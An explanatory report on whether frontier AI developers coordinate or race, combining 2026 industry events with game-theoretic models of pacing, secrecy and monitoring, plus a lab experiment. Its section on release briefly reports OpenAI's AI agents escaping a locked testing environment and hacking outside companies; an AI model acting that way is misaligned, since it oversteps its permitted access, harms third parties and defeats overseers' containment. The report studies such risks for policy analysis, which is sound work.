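# How company governance and safety commitments affect whether frontier AI developers coordinate or race

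## The companies, and what coordinating or racing means for them

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Their leaders also warn that the technology could do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks, and added that commercial incentives can make them worse. A company that takes time to work carefully may lose ground to rivals that do not, and one of those rivals may then build a dangerous model anyway.

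In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own, and that the world still lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

Developers race when each moves faster, or spends less on safety, because it expects its rivals to do the same. They coordinate when they share safety knowledge, keep common safety standards or limit their collective pace, either because they have agreed to or because each expects the others to do so.

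### The frontier developers

OpenAI set off the current AI boom with ChatGPT in November 2022. Its newest top model, presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, dates from 17 November 2026. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose open models anyone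 can download and modify.

The leading companies' models score close together. In mid-November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its general index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI had released the previous Astra only in September. Within weeks Anthropic's model had passed that version on some coding tests, and Google's had passed it on the general index at a lower price. OpenAI then released a stronger successor and cut its standard prices by 20 per cent.

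Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Small delays therefore matter, since a company with a three-month lead gives up nearly half of it by waiting six weeks.

### Where a company can hold back

A developer can hold back when it trains a model, when it uses the model internally and when it releases it.

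Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. UA.News calls it the most expensive and time-consuming stage. A company can slow down by starting this stage late, as Anthropic did when it moved its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027. This delays the later stages too, but such a delay rarely stops all progress. Anthropic continued smaller research projects in the meantime, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time.

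The next stage is internal use. The developer's own staff can use a new model before customers see it, and much of their work goes into the next model. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When AI systems help to build more capable successors, potentially with less and less human involvement, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an experimental waiting period that Anthropic has introduced at this stage. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

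Release is the step the public sees, and developers release some models more widely than others. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Other models go on sale to everyone at once. Publishing an open model goes further, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

It matters which of these steps a company delays. A company that keeps a model off the market while its engineers use it every day gives up revenue, but it may lose little ground in the race to the next model. Withholding a model also doesn't remove all the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No customers were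 involved. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it.

### Three depths of coordination

The shallowest form of coordination is sharing safety knowledge, as when one developer publishes a way to detect deception in a model and its rivals adopt it. Common standards go deeper, requiring every developer to run comparable tests or adopt comparable safeguards before taking a given step. At the deepest level, developers limit their collective pace so that none advances faster than safety work can follow. Amodei's September essay distinguishes the last two, asking for "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He adds that pacing does not mean halting. Siegler (2026)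 observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August 2026 the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

A company can have good reasons to welcome shallow coordination and refuse deep coordination. For example, two pizza shops might deliver along the same icy road. When a driver finds black ice on a bend, his shop can phone a warning to the other. The call costs almost nothing and loses the shop no customers, while a bad crash would frighten customers away from both shops. An agreement to use winter tyres requires more because tyres cost money, but if both shops buy them, neither falls behind, and each owner can inspect the other's cars in the street.

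Now one owner proposes that everybody drive at 30 kilometres an hour. Customers want their pizza hot, so a shop that keeps to 30 while the other drives at 50 will lose orders. Neither owner can see how fast the other's drivers go once they turn the corner, and a third shop across town never joined the agreement. The owner who gladly made the phone call may well refuse the speed limit, even if he believes it would make the road safer.

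AI developers also have trouble seeing what their rivals are doing. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The complaint appeared in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 by the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. An agreement between developers may also leave out the Chinese developers and any American company that chooses not to join.

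The comparison is too favorable to AI developers in one respect, because sharing knowledge can require more of them than a phone call. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check a developer's safety practice. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have so far granted less access than they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

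In practice, a standard can also limit pace. If it requires a safeguard that takes three months to build, it slows any company that does not have the safeguard yet. In remarks collected in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs, and said that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. A company may therefore accept a standard that it already meets and resist one that would slow it down.

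Coordination among the largest developers also has opponents outside that group. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would be writing the rules for everyone else. He has a commercial interest in objecting, as the large companies do in writing the rules. His objection is still valid, because a common standard can make models safer while also keeping newcomers out.

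### Self-governance, and how to tell whether it matters

Self-governance is the set of rules, structures and decisions by which a company limits its own conduct where no law makes it do so. Six influences bear on how it turns out:

- Competitive pressure, which comes from rivals' models, prices and recruiting.
- Safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer states which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. Some make the company's restraint depend on its rivals' conduct, as Anthropic's has since a revision in 2026.
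- Ownership and boards, which settle who can overrule a chief executive.
- Leaders' decisions, which fill whatever room the documents leave.
- Agreements between rivals, such as the White House Accord, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside audits.
- Antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on, possibly including an agreement to slow down.

The companies disagree about how far self-governance can go. OpenAI's November statement relies on standards developers would agree among themselves, and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei wants legislation, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The recent record gives him some support. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study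 finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments.

An arrangement matters only if it leads a company to a decision that commercial interest alone would not have produced. Suppose a developer publishes a safety policy, finishes a model and tests it for three weeks before selling it. If business customers would have refused an untested model, the policy changed nothing, however good the tests were. The policy would have mattered a great deal if it had kept the model back for two more months while a competitor took those customers.

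Real cases are usually less clear-cut. What looks like a company's own caution sometimes comes from a government. OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. Commercial interest can also favor caution, since a company that looks several years ahead has selfish reasons to avoid a disaster.

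Amodei says he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on a theory he calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Where this succeeds, the careful choice has become the profitable one, so the test will show no conflict at the companies that followed. Only the company that went first can get credit under the test, and only while going first still required a sacrifice. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often made such sacrifices, giving up revenue or large parts of its lead. To thezvi, the record looks mixed. Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice and sometimes does not, and at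 other times outside forces settle the matter in ways that are hard to see.

Outsiders have trouble applying the test because they see so little. Often nobody outside a company has used its most capable models. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) cites an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders cannot examine those models or read the internal discussions about them. A release that a company quietly abandons may leave no public trace, so real restraint can go uncounted. Outsiders can just as easily mistake a delay caused by engineering trouble for restraint if the company presents it as prudence.

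Much of the available evidence also comes from the companies being examined. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers relied on public data and what the companies told them, and four of the nine companies they graded (xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral of France) did not answer the survey. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a rough gauge of its progress, but it calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

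The most convincing case for an outsider is therefore one where a company made a public commitment, later had a clear commercial reason to break it, and kept it. Such cases are rare. More often, an outsider knows what the company promised and what it did, but has to infer why from the timing and from what the company gave up.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.
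- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic becomes the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies.
- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI companies endorse slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports.
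- 29 September 2026: Leading US developers sign the voluntary White House Accord.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks, and OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence.
- 3 December 2026: The Accord's signatories and US officials set dates for audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

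## When slowing down pays: formal models of the race

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers have used it for more than a decade to ask when competing AI developers would slow down out of self-interest. Much of their disagreement is about which of two simple games better describes the competition.

People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this argument for racing and rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. A trust dilemma,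 also known as a stag hunt, is a type of coordination game.

### One race, two payoff tables

The same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a small model. Two developers each choose to pause or to race. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one races, it wins unless a disaster strikes. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk of disaster is the same.

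Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a disaster is worth −9 to each developer. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. Calculating the other payoffs in the same way gives a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in both tables are this report's own calculations, and Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| 5 per cent chance of disaster | B pauses | B races |
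|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **A races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −0.45 by racing and −1.4 by pausing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B, so each gets −0.45. Both racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. The unsafe choice is just as tempting in every round of the race game that people played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

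Now raise the chance of disaster to 20 per cent and leave everything else as it was.

| 20 per cent chance of disaster | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, because racing alone is worth −1, but still prefers to race if B races. There are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first.

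The switch comes at a 10 per cent chance of disaster, where the expected value of racing alone is zero. It comes earlier if disaster is worse. For someone who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it comes at 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the switch, which depends on whether a developer still wants to race once its rival has stopped.

This difference determines what a commitment can achieve. In the first table, a promise to pause cannot hold by itself, because both the developer that makes it and the rival that believes it gain by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine, a law or the loss of customers. A fine of more than 0.5 for racing would be enough, since a developer whose rival had paused would then lose by racing. In the second table, a believable promise is enough, because the best reply to a rival that pauses is to pause.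 Each developer there needs evidence that the other has really stopped.

The coordination game also makes it harder to tell whether a commitment overrode commercial interest, because a company that keeps its promise may be choosing the most profitable option, given what it expects its rivals to do. The promise still matters if the two companies would otherwise have settled on racing.

Public statements are weaker evidence of which game developers are playing than they seem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause, provided that all his rivals were certain to join it. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Amodei's preference fits either table, because a player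 in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Hassabis's answer, if he meant it, fits only the second table, but he gave up nothing by saying it.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were the first to model the race formally, in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

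A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in that case lowering safety only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

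More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when teams know their capabilities. With the same numbers, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent for two teams and from 80 to 83 per cent for five. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its safety just enough that the second team no longer finds it worth gambling to overtake, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

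Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The model's main limitation for this report is that each team decides only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

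*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) adds that possibility. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability, *A*, is the total of its past speeds. The model also has a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. This threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

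There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the probability of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Pacing means moving at speed *g*, the same speed as the threshold.

Until a disaster strikes, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

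exp(α*A*_i − β*A*_j)

where *A*_i is its own capability and *A*_j its rival's. The number α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at the rate *r*.

The hazard may rise as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate under which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the true risk.

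The two cutoffs follow from how fast profits grow. Each firm's profit grows at the rate *g*(α − β) when both firms pace and at α − β when both race. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth but exposes both firms to the effective hazard. If the hazard is smaller than that gain, both firms are better off racing.

If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm that paces has profit growth of only *g*α − β, because the rival is catching up and taking business from it. If the firm races too, its profit grows at α − β, which is faster by (1 − *g*)α. The hazard has to exceed this larger number for the firm to gain by slowing down when its rival won't.

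| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of the situation |

In the first row, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no promise to pace can last, but here the firms don't want one because they earn more by racing together. The middle row is the coordination game.

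### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, and 0.9 lies between them. Starting level at the threshold, two firms that pace forever each get

1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4

times their starting rate of profit. Two firms that race forever each get

1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448.

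Pacing is worth 16 per cent more to both firms, but neither can secure it alone. In a separate case, one firm starts ahead, at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20 against its rival's 0.10. It considers pacing until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to join in, pacing first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader therefore does better to race from the start against a rival that always races.

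The loss is small, though, about 1.5 per cent. If the rival instead paces after catching up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 (this report's arithmetic, from the paper's formulas), and the leader gains almost five times what it risked. Provided that the leader can tell at once which kind of rival it has, it comes out ahead on average if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will pace too. A company in this position needs some reason to think that its competitors might follow before it slows down, but it doesn't need to be sure. The numbers in the example are illustrative and were not measured from any industry.

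Faster safety research gives firms more room for restraint, because pacing sacrifices little growth when safety moves nearly as fast as the firms could. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 now lies above both. If *g* falls to 0.05, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and only racing remains.

Pacing can also come too late, because in this model a dangerous AI system stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up with it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as above, two firms that are level do better to wait only if they are no more than about 0.06 units above the threshold, a distance they cover in 0.12 units of time at full speed. The 0.06 figure is again this report's calculation, and it depends on the assumption that going further above the threshold adds no danger. But Fudenberg and Koh find the same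 general pattern, in which firms far above the threshold race even when they follow the pacing strategy.

### What hidden progress does to restraint

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's speed immediately, but real developers can hide progress in unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. Profit and danger both begin at release, which is also when the rival first sees the model.

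Both firms promise to slow down, and each will race if it finds out that the other has broken the promise. A firm that secretly starts racing gets a head start of length *L* before its rival can react. If *L* is large enough, the firm does better by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

The paper gives a general formula for the value of cheating, *B*(*L*), but no figure for this example. The original example doesn't meet the conditions of the paper's result because its danger grows without limit. The calculation below is this report's own and gets a figure by assuming a constant hazard of 0.9 everywhere above the threshold.

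While the rival still paces, the cheating firm's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting at 3 and a hazard of 0.9 work against that, so the expected value of each later moment shrinks at the rate 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. After discovery both firms race and the rate becomes 3 − 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. Adding up the two periods gives

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*) / 2.9

= 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

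Honest pacing is worth 0.4. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 0.4 gives

e^(−2.4*L*) = (1/2.4 − 0.4) / (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.232

*L* = −ln(0.232) / 2.4 ≈ 0.61.

Pacing therefore holds if secrets last no longer than about 0.61 units of time. These units have no calendar length. With a discount rate of 3, a profit that far off counts for only about 16 per cent of the same profit today, so for these firms it is a long wait. The answer is very sensitive to the hazard:

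| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Firms that think the danger is moderate need to see each other's work almost immediately, while firms that think it is severe can tolerate a lot of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

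Armstrong and his co-authors found that information raises the risk, but their model concerns a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and a team that learns it is in a close race has more reason to gamble. In the newer model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping its word and can respond if it isn't. An agreement that lets inspectors confirm a company's pace without telling competitors how good its models are would get more of the second effect and less of the first.

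Even quick detection can discourage firms from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost certainly avoid an endless race. In between, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon find out that its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to go first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes sustainable again only when detection is faster still.

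### Putting months and percentages on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds calendar time to a related model. Three identical developers go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5 per cent of its computing power goes to safety research. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes each later stage less dangerous.

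Two forces make the developers go faster than they would choose to as a group. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this race, since somebody wins the prize in any case. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe destroys the value of all three companies, but each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

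He compares the forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a developer to accept the delay. Under a rule that binds everyone, a 0.25 per cent cut in cumulative hazard is enough, which equals the monthly discount rate. A racing developer requires a cut of 8.3 per cent, of which 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

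| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

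The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 per cent, but under it developers spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on better models, which is close to a halt lasting years. A rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than a year still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

One company that adopts the same near-halt alone achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down, from 50 to 35 per cent, but they don't stop, and the company gives up most of its chance at the prize.

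Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Each developer therefore gains as much as before from going faster, and the race continues at the same pace. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. It would fall further if developers did not respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

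Openness has a stronger effect in the model than audits do. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Several of the most striking figures in this scenario are inputs to the model. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that competition causes an 18-month race, but it does show how a common rule would change one.

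The fit also fails in some conditions:

- when takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months
- when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent
- when a 12-month pause would still leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent
- when more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

In these cases no strength of contest makes 50 per cent the developers' best choice, but they don't necessarily slow down. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the main case and shortens takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the developers spend 95 per cent of their computing power on research.

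The second condition is the most awkward because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, below the level at which his calibration works. He reasonably replies that the chance should be higher during a full-speed takeoff than overall, but nobody knows by how much. In his lower-risk case, where the chance is 25 per cent, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then explains less than half of the gap on average, and the hazard externality explains the larger part.

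Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary pledges than Fudenberg and Koh. In his model, a pledge to keep to the common pace fails because each developer gains by speeding up again. But his developers choose one research share and never revise it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime depends on the threat of such punishment. Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond over time could change the result.

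### How much depends on the assumptions

There are more than three frontier developers in reality, and more competitors generally make restraint harder. In Gan's racing case, which has three developers, the chance of catastrophe would be 53 per cent with two and 81 per cent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In its model, above a certain market size, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Having more firms is less of an obstacle to restraint when each observes at once if another stops. Under that condition, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop at a definite point extends to any number of them.

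Another simplification is to assume that firms are identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states, one ahead of the other. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are close, as the leading AI companies seem to be. When the gap is wide, the leader may fear a catastrophe enough to pause, while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. In that case, a commitment by the leading company would slow only that company, and its lead would shrink until the temptation to race returned.

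The firms in these models care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else. Other motives would make it harder. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry.

Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes governments. A government could fine companies that race, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, or it could treat another country's developers as rivals. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where no higher authority could impose such a fine.

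*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the starting assumption that greater danger makes restraint more attractive. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. The choice then depends on the fear of being overtaken, however large the disaster. The harm cancels out only if the expected loss is the same whether a player waits or deploys. That may be true for a company that is sure its rivals will go ahead regardless, but not where one company's slowdown leads others to slow down, because waiting then makes the catastrophe less likely.

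### When leaders disagree about the danger

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree on it, but the leaders of real AI companies do not. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

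The payoff tables show how disagreement about risk can lead both developers to race. Suppose developer A believes the chance of disaster is 5 per cent and developer B believes it is 20 per cent. A goes by the first table and races whatever B does. B goes by the second table and would have paused with a rival that shared its estimate. But B knows that A will race, so it compares −2.6 for pausing with −1.8 for racing, and races too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which people who all mean to act responsibly disagree about what is safe and the least cautious of them can determine the outcome.

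The same thing happens in the model with a safety threshold. A firm that estimates the hazard at 0.4, below the lower cutoff of 0.5, will break any agreement to pace, and a firm that estimates it at 0.9 will then race too. Only a firm that estimates it above 1 would gain by pacing against a rival that never slows down, and it could keep the frontier safe only until the rival overtook it.

Leaders may also agree that AI is dangerous while each believes that their own company is the careful one. Suppose each puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if it wins and 20 per cent if its rival wins. Racing alone then looks worth 0.5 to each, as in the first table, so neither will stop even if the other does. If the other races, racing too raises a company's expected payoff from −2.6 to −1.05. This gain is bigger than in either table because winning now also keeps the technology from a rival the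 company considers less careful. Two companies that fear each other's models can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both could have paused if they had shared an estimate of 20 per cent. A promise to slow down does not change each company's belief that it is the more careful one, but test results on both companies' models might, if both accept them.

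## How competitive pressure changes safety decisions

In formal models, each player calculates the value of every choice. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied what people actually do by turning the AI race into an online game played for money, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished, and included 338 in their main analysis. Each person ran a company racing against one other company for "technological supremacy".

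### People in a race

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, whatever the rival did.

| Points for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.

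Only winners, including players who tied for first place, risked a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. A winner's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers kept the points they had earned in the rounds.

These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. If two players both choose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a race, each ends with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points. This is true even where the maximum risk is 90 per cent, because one Unsafe choice in nine then carries a risk of only 10 per cent.

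After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how that person played. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

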